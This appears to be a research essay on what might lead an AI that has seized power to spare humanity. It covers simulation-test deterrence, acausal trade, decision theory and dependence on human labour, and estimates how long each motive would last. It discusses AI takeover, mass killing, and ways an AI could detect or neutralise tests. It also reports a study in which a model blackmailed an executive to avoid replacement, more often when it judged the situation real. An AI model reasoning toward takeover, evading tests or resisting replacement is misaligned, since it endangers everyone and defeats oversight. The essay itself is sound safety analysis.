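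After that, people would be useful mainly against a disaster that disabled every machine at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI estimates a one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster, and that people would have a 5% chance of surviving it and restarting the AI. They would then be worth 50 billionths of its resources, or 3,000 times the loss from the month's delay. If sealed copies of the AI, built to several different designs, reduced the chance of losing every machine to one in a billion, people would be worth only 50 trillionths, or three times the loss from the delay. The AI would then do better without them if the chance of their ruining everything was above about one in 30 billion.

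The best substitute depends on the kind of failure that the AI wants to guard against.

| What the AI keeps | If it later needs people | If all its working machines fail |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | They are already there | They might restart it, if they were able and willing |
| Frozen embryos | Machines could raise them | Nobody could thaw them |
| Sealed machine copies | They help only if they hold records of people | They could restart the AI, unless they had the same flaw |
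| Stored instructions | Machines might recreate people from them | They need someone to read and follow them |

Living people can feed themselves, have children and follow written instructions without any working machine, which none of the substitutes can do. But A. Nobody concedes that an AI doesn't truly need humans, since it could almost certainly design something to do their job, and that it might not tolerate even a negligible threat from them. A commenter on the essay thought sealed artificial systems would be more robust than a human population with unpredictable politics.

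### Once the AI has made up its mind

Someone who answered the 2023 letter in the voice of an AI accepted the case for keeping options open, but only for a while. The AI said it would probably keep people "in some form" until it knew they were no help, because that would take few resources. But its top priority would be to work out its strategy, and it expected to become able to think of everything that mattered. Unless people were useful for some more concrete reason, it warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long."

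The imaginary AI is right that uncertainty protects people only while it lasts. In the two-period example, the AI spares everyone in the first period and still kills them 99% of the time in the second. An AI might understand its own code within days, but it couldn't learn what exists in galaxies it hasn't reached just by thinking. Turchin advises it to put off every irreversible act until it has either finished improving itself or explored the whole universe. It would probably finish improving itself first, perhaps by billions of years. An AI also doesn't need certainty before it acts. It will stop waiting once it expects to gain less from further learning than it loses by keeping people around.

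The words "in some form" are just as worrying, because they allow for storage. Turchin asks that any killing be reversible because the AI might later find new uses for people, and so he concedes that storage may be enough. He also suggests that an AI short of materials could upload everyone and recreate the Earth when resources were easier to obtain. Miller and his co-authors similarly ask the AI to at least make sure it has the technical ability to bring people back. They think reviving humanity would take a lot of resources, perhaps more than sparing it. If they are wrong about that, an AI that wanted people only in case it needed them later could follow their advice and leave nobody alive.

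### The smallpox virus

People have faced a similar decision about the smallpox virus. In 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed that the disease no longer existed in nature. By the mid-1980s, it had gathered all known stocks of the virus into two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union (now Russia), and a WHO committee recommended destroying them. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999), WHO committees and governing bodies then proposed three successive dates for the destruction.

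| Date for destruction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 1993 | Scientists raised concerns about public health and research, and the date passed |
| 30 June 1995 | WHO's Executive Board postponed its consideration of the proposal |
| 30 June 1999 | WHO kept the virus for further research |

When WHO surveyed its 191 member states in 1998, 74 of the 79 that replied favored destroying the virus, one opposed it and four were undecided. WHO's expert committee was more divided in January 1999. Five members wanted to destroy the stocks by June, two wanted to destroy them eventually but review the question in five years, and two wanted to keep them. Those who wanted to keep the virus made what amounts to an option-value argument, that nobody should rule out scientific discoveries it might later make possible. Others agreed that such discoveries could be useful but worried more that the virus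 might escape.

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, authorized a further "temporary" retention of the stocks in *Smallpox eradication* (2002) because the research would not be finished that year. In 2011 it reaffirmed that the stocks should eventually be destroyed, but it set no date. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that most of WHO's advisers thought live virus was no longer needed to develop safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved, but was still needed to develop antiviral drugs. American regulators had approved the first drug for smallpox in 2018, and the advisers wanted a second that worked differently. WHO inspectors visited the American stocks again in the spring of 2026, more than 32 years after the first date set for destroying them.

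So people can put off an irreversible act for decades, even when most of them favor it, if someone keeps finding a use for the thing they plan to destroy. But they kept only samples of smallpox in two guarded laboratories, and they never debated letting it circulate again. In 1999 every member of the committee agreed to keep copies of the virus's DNA and some killed virus, whatever happened to the live stocks. An AI that treated humanity the same way might keep genomes and brain scans without hesitation, debate whether to keep a few living people in a sealed habitat, and let everyone else die.

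New technology has since made destruction less final. Scientists reported in 2016 that they had made horsepox, a related virus, from scratch, and WHO says the smallpox virus can now be made from published information. If people can recreate the virus, destroying the stocks loses less of value but also provides less protection. Likewise, as an AI got better at recreating people, its reason to keep them alive would weaken.

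The comparison has limits. WHO seeks agreement among its members, so some of the delay may reflect deadlock more than a judgment about the value of waiting. An AI acting alone would not need anyone's agreement. Researchers also want live virus mainly to develop defenses against smallpox, whereas an AI that had killed everyone would have little need for defenses against humans. Finally, humans kept alive could plan an escape, which the virus can't do, although it may leak out of a laboratory.

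WHO's records also include cases in which people destroyed smallpox samples without waiting long. In June 2014, staff at an American facility found 16 old vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus, including a previously unknown strain. Scientists sequenced the virus and then destroyed all the vials.

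## Testing the simulation and distant-payment motives

An AI that seems to have seized power might be in a simulation that somebody is running to test it. The testers may reward it for sparing humans or switch it off for killing them. Even an AI that is certain its world is real might spare people if distant civilizations it will never meet would promote its goals in return.

### Nelson's promise

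Rolf Nelson made his 2007 promise in order to create this doubt. He imagined a rogue AI that wants to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. He planned to deter it as follows:

1. Before anyone has built such an AI, Nelson publicly promises that if people end up with a friendly AI instead, he will ask it to recreate the rogue one.
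2. The friendly AI gives this copy the goals, beliefs and observations that the real rogue AI would have had, and runs it until it has to decide whether to destroy humanity.
3. If the copy attacks, Nelson switches it off and it never finishes its calculation. If it rewrites itself to be friendly, he lets it finish.
4. A real rogue AI that has read the internet knows about the promise. It can't tell whether it is the original or the copy, so it may decide not to attack.

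Nelson added another promise in case he had chosen a poor one. He would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then act as if he had made that one.

The philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a similar puzzle in 2004. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made an exact copy of him and will torture the copy unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, not entirely comfortably, that Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the copy. A writer on a blog devoted to Nelson's idea doubted that Elga would really give in. One of the blog's posts, *Things that could go wrong* (2007), calls the plan a possible "last line of defense" because it could fail in so many ways.

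### How likely a test has to be

In a test, an AI that spares people gains the reward. In the real world, it only bears the cost. If it cares equally about resources in both places, it should spare people when

*chance of a test × reward > chance that the world is real × cost of sparing people*

so the chance of a test has to be greater than *cost* / (*reward* + *cost*).

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests a reward of ten planets for an AI that gives up one. The AI should then give up the planet if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is above one in 11, or about 9%. If it thinks the testers are only 50% likely to deliver the reward, the reward is worth five planets to it and the threshold rises to about 17%.

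But ten planets would not make up for a month's delay, which would lose an AI about a quarter of a galaxy. Matolcsi says the payment should grow in proportion to the loss. He estimates that a year's delay would lose an AI at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach, even if aliens were competing for the same space. He thinks enough people would contribute to a payment of one part in ten million. That is again ten times the loss, so the threshold is still 9%.

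His testers would be a civilization that had solved alignment and spread across much of the universe. They would simulate societies about to build advanced AI and see what each AI did after taking over. To earn the planets, an AI would have to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it could never harm them later. It would have to do this before it became smart enough to work out whether it was in a simulation. An AI that harmed people, or that first investigated whether it was in a simulation, could expect at most a server to run on.

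Some AIs would want something other than planets. If an AI cared only about its own survival, Matolcsi would guarantee that survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values. He would give it a 50% chance if it merely left people safe, and at most 25% if it harmed them needlessly. Such an AI has little use for one more planet, so even a small chance that it is being tested might persuade it to cooperate. He admits that it could instead conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy live forever, and he doesn't know which plan it would choose.

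### Why an AI might suspect a test

The usual reason for an AI to suspect it is in a simulation is the simulation argument. Advanced civilizations could run many simulations of their own past, and if they do, most minds that seem to live in that past are simulated. Turchin applies this to young AIs, arguing that later civilizations would find the creation of the first superintelligence especially interesting and so would simulate it more often than most events.

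Turchin also makes the test harder for an AI to escape. The testers might themselves be living in a simulation, and an AI that broke out of one level might find others watching it from the next. An AI that seemed to have been built in China might be an American one being tested in a virtual China. He thinks developers could create this doubt just by announcing that they might use several levels and would choose the number at random. He also drops the requirement that humans succeed in building a friendly AI. A friendly AI anywhere in the universe could run the tests, and an AI has its own reasons to test any successor it designs.

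Turchin puts the chance that an AI is in a simulation at 50% or more. He gives at least a 10% chance that such a simulation is testing the AI's behavior, and a 10% chance that such a test is mainly about whether the AI harms its creators. Multiplied together, these give at least a 0.5% chance that the AI is in a simulation of that kind. Since he expects sparing people to take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, he concludes that it would gain at least 5,000 times what it used.

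The three estimates are guesses, and the conclusion also depends on how much the AI would lose by failing. At 0.5%, the reward has to be worth 199 times what the AI gives up to earn it. An AI that wants to survive might value passing the test that highly, but Donald Hobson pointed out, in a comment that Turchin reports, that an AI that wants real paperclips might not. If its world is simulated, nothing it does there makes any real paperclips, so it may as well act as if the world is real. Turchin replies that developers might test an AI before releasing it, and that an AI that failed would never get to act in the real world. Matolcsi answers the objection more directly, because the testers in his proposal reward the AI with planets in the real world.

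An AI might still try to find out whether it is being tested. Matolcsi doubts that a young AI could, because the testers could tamper with its senses and even its reasoning. If necessary, they could use real planets surrounded by fake stars. This seems right for an AI that has only just taken over, but the argument depends on the AI taking the possibility of a test seriously. Matolcsi notes that some very politically shrewd people would never let a simulation argument influence them.

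### Payment without contact

The testers could also make their offer without a simulation. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the universe into branches that can no longer affect one another. Humans may solve alignment in some branches and lose control in others. The successful humans could work out what the AIs in the other branches want and build some of it, on condition that those AIs would spare the humans in their branches. This would be acausal trade, because each side would act on its prediction of the other. Distant civilizations in our own branch could make the same offer. Matolcsi considers his proposal a form of acausal trade, but he thinks simulations make it easier to reason about.

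Whether an AI would accept depends partly on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose between actions. Philosophers compare these rules using Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million only if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind.

- Causal decision theory chooses the act that will cause the best result. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so you take both.
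- Evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news. People who take one box nearly always find the million in it, so you take one.
- Functional decision theory chooses the best output for your decision procedure, wherever that procedure is running or someone is predicting it. You take one box, because the predictor was in effect running your procedure when it filled them.

If the boxes are transparent and you can see the million, evidential decision theory also recommends taking both, because your choice no longer gives you evidence about whether the million is there. Functional decision theory still recommends taking one. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique, says that taking both is rational here because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though people who take one box usually end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed functional decision theory, think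 that whether a choice is rational depends on how well the people who make it fare.

The three theories agree more about tests than about payments from other branches.

| Decision theory | If the AI may be in a test | If the AI is sure its world is real |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | It may spare people, because doing so could cause a reward | Payers in other branches give it no reason to |
| Evidential | It may spare people, and also counts its choice as evidence of what its copies do | It may spare people if its choice is evidence that others are paying for its goals elsewhere |
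| Functional | It may spare people if that is the best policy across all its copies | It may still do so, even though nobody will pay it in this branch |

The entries in the last column apply only if the AI cares about other branches. An AI that wants paperclips only in its own branch gains nothing when people in another branch make some. Evidential reasoning could also give the AI a reason to kill humans, if it took killing them as a sign that it was the kind of ruthless agent that prospers.

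Some commenters told Matolcsi that the simulations were a distraction, since an AI that maximizes expected value would care about the total payment and not about how many copies received it. He agreed about that kind of AI but still wanted to run the simulations in case the first AI to take over reasoned causally. That precaution is sensible, because we can't assume that an AI powerful enough to take over would follow an acausal theory. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out, such theories can do best by their own standards without helping an agent acquire more resources.

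### Bostrom's Hail Mary

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who devised the simulation argument, suggested designing an AI to want this kind of trade. He meant it as a fallback in case developers could not work out how to give an AI human values.

Developers would give the AI a second goal that it could not achieve alone but that distant AIs could easily help with. For example, it might want a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file, to exist in every region of the universe too far away for it to reach. Alien AIs would work out what the file was and make copies, and in return our AI would do some of what they wanted. If a few of them cared about the species that build AIs, they could ask it to look after humans. The alien AIs would not need to know anything about individual humans, because our AI would provide the help.

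Bostrom's formula for the AI's overall goal is, leaving out a negligible term,

*U* = *U*₁ × (1 + 0.1 × *U*₂)

where *U*₁ is how well the AI does at its main goal, perhaps making paperclips, and *U*₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make the file. He supposes that the AI controls 100 billion galaxies, and calculates that it would give up as many as a billion of them to persuade 1% of the aliens. His own formula gives a tenth of that, because raising *U*₂ from zero to 1% raises *U* by only a thousandth. He then assumes that the aliens capture 1% of the gain, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence over what they do. He concludes that humans would get a thousand galaxies. The corrected figure is a hundred, which is still vastly more than they need to survive.

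The plan would require developers to install the second goal correctly after failing to install the first. They might manage this, because a file is much easier to define than human welfare. But the plan also depends on alien AIs guessing which file to make, and on acausal trade in general turning out cooperatively. It gives no reason to expect an AI without such a goal to spare anyone, and Bostrom suggests that an ordinary paperclip maximizer might not find the trade profitable.

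### Simulators with other wishes

A simulator might reward an AI for killing people. One commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations, in which young AIs prospered by ignoring humans. Since such an AI would be more likely than humans to win control of the universe, it could run more simulations than they could.

Matolcsi answered that running the simulations would take few resources compared with rewarding the AIs inside them. An AI that values every planet equally would not give up ten planets to stop a copy of itself from giving up one. Many humans would happily give up ten to save the Earth, because they care far more about the first inhabited planet than about the billionth. This is a good reason to expect kind simulators to offer more than ruthless ones, at least when the ruthless ones only want to save resources. Simulators with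 other motives might want almost anything. Matolcsi grants that the AI may ignore all simulators if there are too many plausible kinds, though he thinks a successful humanity would stand out as the most likely.

The AI could also make itself immune to the offer. Another critic of Nelson's plan suggested that a rogue AI would alter itself so that it could not understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Nelson's copy of the AI would do the same, so switching the copy off would achieve nothing. Soares likewise expects sensible agents to ignore threats, since giving in to them encourages more. This is a serious problem for Nelson, and for Turchin, who wants simulators to punish AIs that fail. It matters less for Matolcsi, because he tries to ensure that every AI he simulates ends up better off for having existed, and an AI has no reason to make itself ignore an offer that benefits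 it.

### Whether anyone would pay

Soares had written in an earlier post that decision theory does not entitle people to nice things. He argued that an AI will not give half the universe to anyone who can offer it less in return, and that humans today can't fool a superintelligence with a simulation. Matolcsi agreed with both points, but replied that he was asking for one planet, and that the AI would be compensated by people who already controlled a universe.

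Soares also doubted that the winners would want to pay. He guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, so they might prefer to use all their resources in their own universe. Matolcsi replied that a minority could pay out of its own share. He promised to contribute because he feared that after a million safe years he would no longer see the point.

A commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a promise if it took only one part in 100 million of his money. The commenter replied that people can spare small sums today because extra money does little for them, whereas future people who wanted to maximize happiness could use every star. The promise is weak evidence of what anyone will do in a million years. But an AI doesn't need to be sure of payment, and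 someone would pay unless all of future humanity lost interest.

### How many branches survived

Soares's strongest objection concerns how much the winners could afford. Suppose humans keep control in a fraction *q* of the relevant branches. To make the trade worthwhile, the winners in each branch must pay at least

*cost of sparing people* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

The table shows this calculation for an AI that loses one part in 60 billion of its resources by waiting a month. The last fraction comes from Soares, and the others are illustrative.

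| Branches in which humans keep control | Share of their universe the winners must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 part in 15 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 60 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 60,000 |
| 1 in 60 billion | All of it |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ (about 40 billion trillion) | About 600 billion times as much as they have |

A person may put the chance of success at 20% because they don't know whether the problem is easy enough that humans succeed in nearly all branches or so hard that they fail in nearly all. This is different from thinking that humans succeed in 20% of branches. Soares thinks that if we fail, saving the same people would probably have required 75 or more coin-flip accidents to go differently. The survivors in successful branches could then hardly buy a single star for everyone who had died.

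Matolcsi found this implausible, since an illness, a scandal or a war could change who works on alignment and how well. He also argued that the payers need not be close copies of us. Branches that split off generations ago would contain different people, some of whom might have handled AI much better. Soares agreed that the odds improve quickly going back 50 years. But the people in those branches would have far more lost populations to rescue, and might care most about the ones closest to their own. They would also have trouble telling civilizations that really existed from ones they could only imagine.

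As the two began drafting a bet for a panel of judges to decide, Soares conceded part of the argument. He accepted that payers could avoid the last problem by watching for real species in their own territory that were about to launch a misaligned AI, and called his earlier argument on this point "straightforwardly incorrect". He also agreed that a meaningful share of aliens might pay out of obligation rather than on a whim.

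He did not accept that people should expect to live. Payers who can hide from an AI and test it can also reveal themselves and buy its humans, so he thinks the plan amounts to selling people to aliens, which is more likely to turn out strange than pleasant. Distant friends might also find it easier to simulate people after they die than to pay an AI to keep them alive. Matolcsi would pay the full ten planets for living people but only two for uploads, and other payers might not share his preference. The trade is quite likely to be affordable if we count civilizations unlike our own, but those are also the payers least likely to insist on living humans.

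### Very small probabilities

An AI that thinks a test is extremely unlikely might ignore the possibility, as people ignore most remote risks. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any general policy on such cases has awkward results. A "reckless" agent will give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one, while a "timid" agent will sometimes refuse a slightly lower chance of success no matter how much larger the prize is.

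A timid AI, which disregards tiny chances of huge rewards, might ignore the testers. A reckless AI would act on such chances, but it would then also have to consider any other offer of a large enough reward, including one for killing people. Turchin replies that the chance of being in a simulation is not small. Matolcsi's offer doesn't rely on tiny chances either. It promises ten planets for each one the AI gives up, so it works only if the AI puts the chance of a paid test at about 10% or more. The simulation motive is strongest if an AI can reach a figure like that by ordinary reasoning.

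### What present models do

Current models behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an invented scenario in which a model could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) presents evidence that suspecting a test makes models less likely to act covertly against their instructions.

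Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* that models varied a good deal, but those that reasoned better about such problems tended to favor evidential decision theory.

These results fit the idea that the possibility of being tested can restrain an AI, but they are very weak evidence about a superintelligence. The models had learned from human writing about tests and Newcomb's problem, and what a model says about a puzzle may not match how it would act with a universe at stake. They also suspected tests that engineers had built, often with obvious clues, whereas an AI that had taken over would have to suspect that its whole world was a test. And Claude behaved much worse when it said the situation was real, which most AIs would conclude after a takeover unless someone had given them a good reason to doubt it.

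## Working out how long a motive lasts

A motive that protects people on the day an AI takes over may be gone a century later. People survive only if the AI has sufficient reason to spare them at every moment, because a single lapse could be enough for it to kill them all. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that humanity will probably never regain control after losing it, so an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

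An AI that no longer has a reason to spare people still needs a reason to kill them, and if it kept frozen embryos or good brain scans, it might later bring some of them back. But it has a reason to get rid of people for as long as they could build a rival superintelligence, so even a short period without a reason to spare them would be dangerous.

### What would end each motive

Most of the motives depend on something that the AI lacks or doesn't know, and they end when it gets the thing or finds out. Few of these events come with dates. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, debate when AIs will be able to do without human workers. (Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR, which measures what AIs can do, and Timothy B. Lee is a journalist who has written about robots for years.)

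| Why the AI spares people | What ends the motive | When |
|---|---|---|
| It needs workers and repair crews | Robots can do the work | Cotra: more likely than not within 10 years. Lee: a median of 50 years |
| It can't yet afford to scan everyone's brain | Scanning becomes cheap | No estimate |
| It learns from living people | Study stops yielding anything useful | One generation to billions of years |
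| It might find a use for them later | It settles its strategy | No estimate |
| Somebody might be testing or paying it | It concludes that nobody is | No estimate |
| It wants a good record | It meets other civilizations, or concludes that there are none | Contact in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, on the grabby aliens model |

The events need not happen in this order. An AI might settle its strategy, or decide that nobody is testing it, after a few days of thought, whereas robots take years to build. Its need for human labor could therefore outlast some of its subtler motives. Meeting aliens might not end its wish for a good record, since aliens that kept watching would give it a reason to keep behaving well.

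### Dependence on human workers

Kaj Sotala's *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments* (2012) cites Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that machines would need us to help them reproduce. So far he has been right, since people mine the quartz for computer chips, turn it into silicon wafers, run the machines that etch them and keep the power stations working.

A population of AIs would need humans until it became self-sufficient, which *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines as being able to keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. Its robots would have to repair and eventually replace everything it runs on, and it would need new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones ran out. If the AIs killed everyone before they reached that point, they would soon shut down too.

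Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, came to a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started with the hypothesis that AI was not conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might kill everyone. They found this would be very hard but not impossible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The AI would have to keep killing after society began to collapse, which it could do only if it no longer needed human support.

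An AI that depends on people can still rule them. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AIs could plausibly take over and keep firm control while they still needed humans for key physical tasks. Lee imagines workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace the workers, though he hopes people would refuse.

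Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, treats AI-directed human labor as the first stage of very fast industrial growth. It estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold as workers became more productive, firms became better run and people moved from desk jobs to manual ones. An AI at this stage might want more manual workers than the economy has now.

The AI would not need everyone, though. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people, about 1% of humanity or less, though her guess may leave out the farmers, doctors and others those workers rely on. Lee doubts that a few thousand people would be enough while robots still had gaps in their abilities, because the remaining tasks would be scattered around the world. If a machine can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody there still has to do the rest. Cotra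 warns that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could get by with a few whom it had coerced or won over. Its need for labor would then protect hardly anyone else.

### How soon robots could do the work

Cotra thinks AIs might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten. In an October 2025 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, she expected AIs to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task by the early 2030s. She thought that within another year or two, they could be running chip factories, making repairs and gathering raw materials without human labor. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

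Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robots' bodies. Lee says no robot yet matches the touch and precision of a human hand, and that a prototype may run for only an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades. He also doubts that AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough brains. She expects AIs to pick up the missing skills by trial and error, or through training, because automating chip production would be so profitable.

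Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also thinks bodies are a minor obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and amputees have farmed and welded with two-fingered hooks. Using US government data on what each industry buys from the others, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Growth would be slower at first. Electricity supply would take about four years to double, while the number of robots could grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. These periods begin only when AI can do all human cognitive work, and Binder thinks nobody knows whether that will happen in 2030 or 2050.

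Tesla's experience supports Lee. The company planned to build 5,000 Optimus humanoid robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. As of July 2026, it had not disclosed any verified units from its production line, as Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports, and Elon Musk was calling Optimus the hardest product Tesla had ever had to scale up. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extrapolates recent production trends to about 75 million humanoids by 2031, but calls that figure much more speculative than its projections for other robots.

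Such delays are better evidence of how fast human manufacturers work than of how fast a superintelligence would work if it designed its own robots and ran the factories. They still matter, because an AI that took over soon would start with whatever robots people had built by then.

### When human workers stop being useful

Even a self-sufficient AI might keep its workers for a while. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names three thresholds for automating an industry:

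- **Adequacy:** machines can just barely keep the industry going without people.
- **Parity:** losing the machines would slow the industry more than losing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** the industry would do better without the people, as chess computers now do without human partners.

An AI could survive without human workers once its whole supply chain reached adequacy, but it would keep benefiting from them until supremacy. If killing them delayed its expansion by a year, it would lose about one five-billionth of the resources it could ever reach, twelve times what it would lose by waiting a month to keep Earth livable.

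Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are. A cautious AI would keep them alive until it was sure it could replace them, but a reckless one might kill them too early and then break down.

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario, shows how robots and brain scans could make human workers and living research subjects unnecessary at almost the same time. An AI expands around humans for about three months, then kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in mid-2030. A summary of the scenario says that the AI strikes once it has enough robots. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival. The dates are not firm predictions. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but their median dates were somewhat later.

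### One generation or billions of years

The participants in the 2012 discussion disagreed about how long an AI would want to study people. One thought a single generation would provide more than enough data. The commenter who had proposed that AIs would study their origins to predict aliens thought it could take billions of years for an AI to learn everything it could from studying humans.

Both could be right, because an AI could go on studying humans long after it stopped needing living ones. Astronomers still learn from century-old photographs of the sky, and an AI could likewise record one generation of humans and analyze the recordings for as long as it liked. Slow changes, such as the spread of a religion, may take many generations to observe, but the AI could run emulated societies at high speed instead of waiting. It would need living people for billions of years only if it kept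 thinking of useful questions that no record or emulation could answer. The longer estimate assumes this, and the commenter gave little reason to accept it.

If the AI let people live for only one more generation, they would be extinct well within Greenblatt's 300 years. Even the commenter who favored billions of years expected human history to matter less once AIs had met advanced aliens.

### How small risks add up

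Suppose that the chance of protection ending is the same every year. Then

*chance that people are still protected after t years* = (1 − *yearly chance that protection ends*)ᵗ

The rates in this table are illustrations, since nobody has estimated the real ones.

| Yearly chance that protection ends | Still protected after 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
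| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The yearly risk has to be below about 0.23% for people to have an even chance of lasting 300 years. It has to be below about one in 700 million for them to have an even chance of lasting the 500 million years that an AI might wait to meet aliens.

Assuming a constant risk is probably too pessimistic, because an AI does not decide afresh each year at random. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its motive is permanent and a 50% chance that the motive has a 2% chance of failing each year. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in the first row of the table, but the chance that people are still protected after 300 years is just over 50%, compared with 5% if the risk stayed at 1% a year. Most of the danger comes early, and if people were still alive after two centuries, that would be good evidence that the motive was permanent.

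The risk could also fall as the AI became more secure. If it started at 1% a year and halved every century, people would have about a 17% chance of surviving 300 years and about a 13% chance of surviving forever. If it started at 0.1% and halved at the same rate, their chance of surviving forever would be 82%. People can survive indefinitely only if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough, however low it starts.

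### Gaps between motives

No single motive has to last forever if another replaces it before it ends. An AI might spare people at first because it needed workers, then because it was still unsure of its strategy, and much later because it expected to meet aliens.

The most dangerous gap probably comes soon after robots can do all the work. By then the AI has lost its most practical reason to keep people alive, and keeping Earth livable would require it to slow an industrial expansion that is still under way. On Binder's estimates, this expansion would last for years, since the electricity supply would take about six years to quadruple.

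Turchin has suggested that scanning everyone's brain would take a lot of a young AI's resources, so it might keep people alive until a later stage, when it had less use for their atoms. Another commenter agreed that scanning might take a lot of resources early on, but replied that by the time an AI could freeze brains or preserve them chemically on a large scale, doing so should take far fewer resources than housing everyone in space. An AI that wanted only the information in people's brains could then store the brains and let the people die.

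Several motives are safer than one, especially if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an AI has three motives, any one of which is enough to protect people, and each has a 10% chance of failing within a century. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if half of each motive's risk comes from a single event that would end all three, the chance rises to about 5%.

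A single event could end or outweigh several of the AI's motives for keeping humans alive. If the AI could emulate human brains accurately and with few resources, it could use the emulations instead of living people as research subjects and as the human checkers it might want for catching its mistakes. If it concluded that there were no aliens, it would lose interest in both predicting and impressing them. Better robots would replace human workers and make people less useful as a backup. A change in the AI's goals, or its defeat by another AI, could end every motive at once. If people tried to build a rival AI, the danger they posed could outweigh all the reasons for keeping them.

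### What could make protection last longer

Some of the drawbacks of keeping people alive disappear with time. The AI has to slow its early expansion only once. If it has already waited a month so that Earth stayed livable, killing everyone a thousand years later won't recover the galaxies it lost by waiting.

Turchin also argues that an AI gains less from killing people as it expands. He thinks the gain could be very high during a takeover, and still high while the AI is using Earth's atoms to build solar collectors around the Sun. After that, sparing humans only requires leaving a gap in the collectors so that light reaches Earth, which he puts at about a trillionth of the AI's resources. For an AI that controls a galaxy, he suggests something like 10⁻³⁵. Both figures look too low, though he is right that the share falls enormously. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's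 light, which would be about 5 × 10⁻²¹ of the light in a galaxy of 100 billion similar stars.

A critic answered that the AI should care about the absolute amount of resources, because an advanced AI could do far more with the same resources than a young one. This objection works against a motive of fixed size, but some motives protect everything the AI owns, and these grow as it does. A one-in-a-billion chance that people will save it from disaster is worth a billionth of a planet if it owns one planet, and a hundred galaxies if it owns 100 billion galaxies. But the expected loss from a one-in-a-billion chance that people will ruin everything grows just as fast, so expansion strengthens the case for keeping people alive only if the AI can make that danger very small.

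The AI could also bind itself, either by rewriting its code so that it could never harm people, as Matolcsi's testers would require, or by building a separate AI to guard them. Such a commitment would be the best protection against the yearly risk of a lapse, because people would no longer depend on the AI having a good reason to spare them each year. An AI that wanted payment or a good reputation might agree to it if the other party insisted on lasting protection. An AI that was only keeping its options open would refuse, because it would lose the option of killing people later. A commitment also could not protect people from a rival that defeats the AI and never made the same promise.

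Habit or neglect might also help keep people alive. Stocks of the smallpox virus still exist more than three decades after the first date set for their destruction, and an AI might similarly keep postponing a decision about humans that hardly mattered to it. Once people take up a negligible share of its resources, it may never reconsider whether to keep them. People on an intact Earth with natural sunlight could survive being ignored for a very long time, as long as the AI's other projects didn't disturb the planet, but people in a sealed habitat would die if the AI stopped maintaining the air supply.

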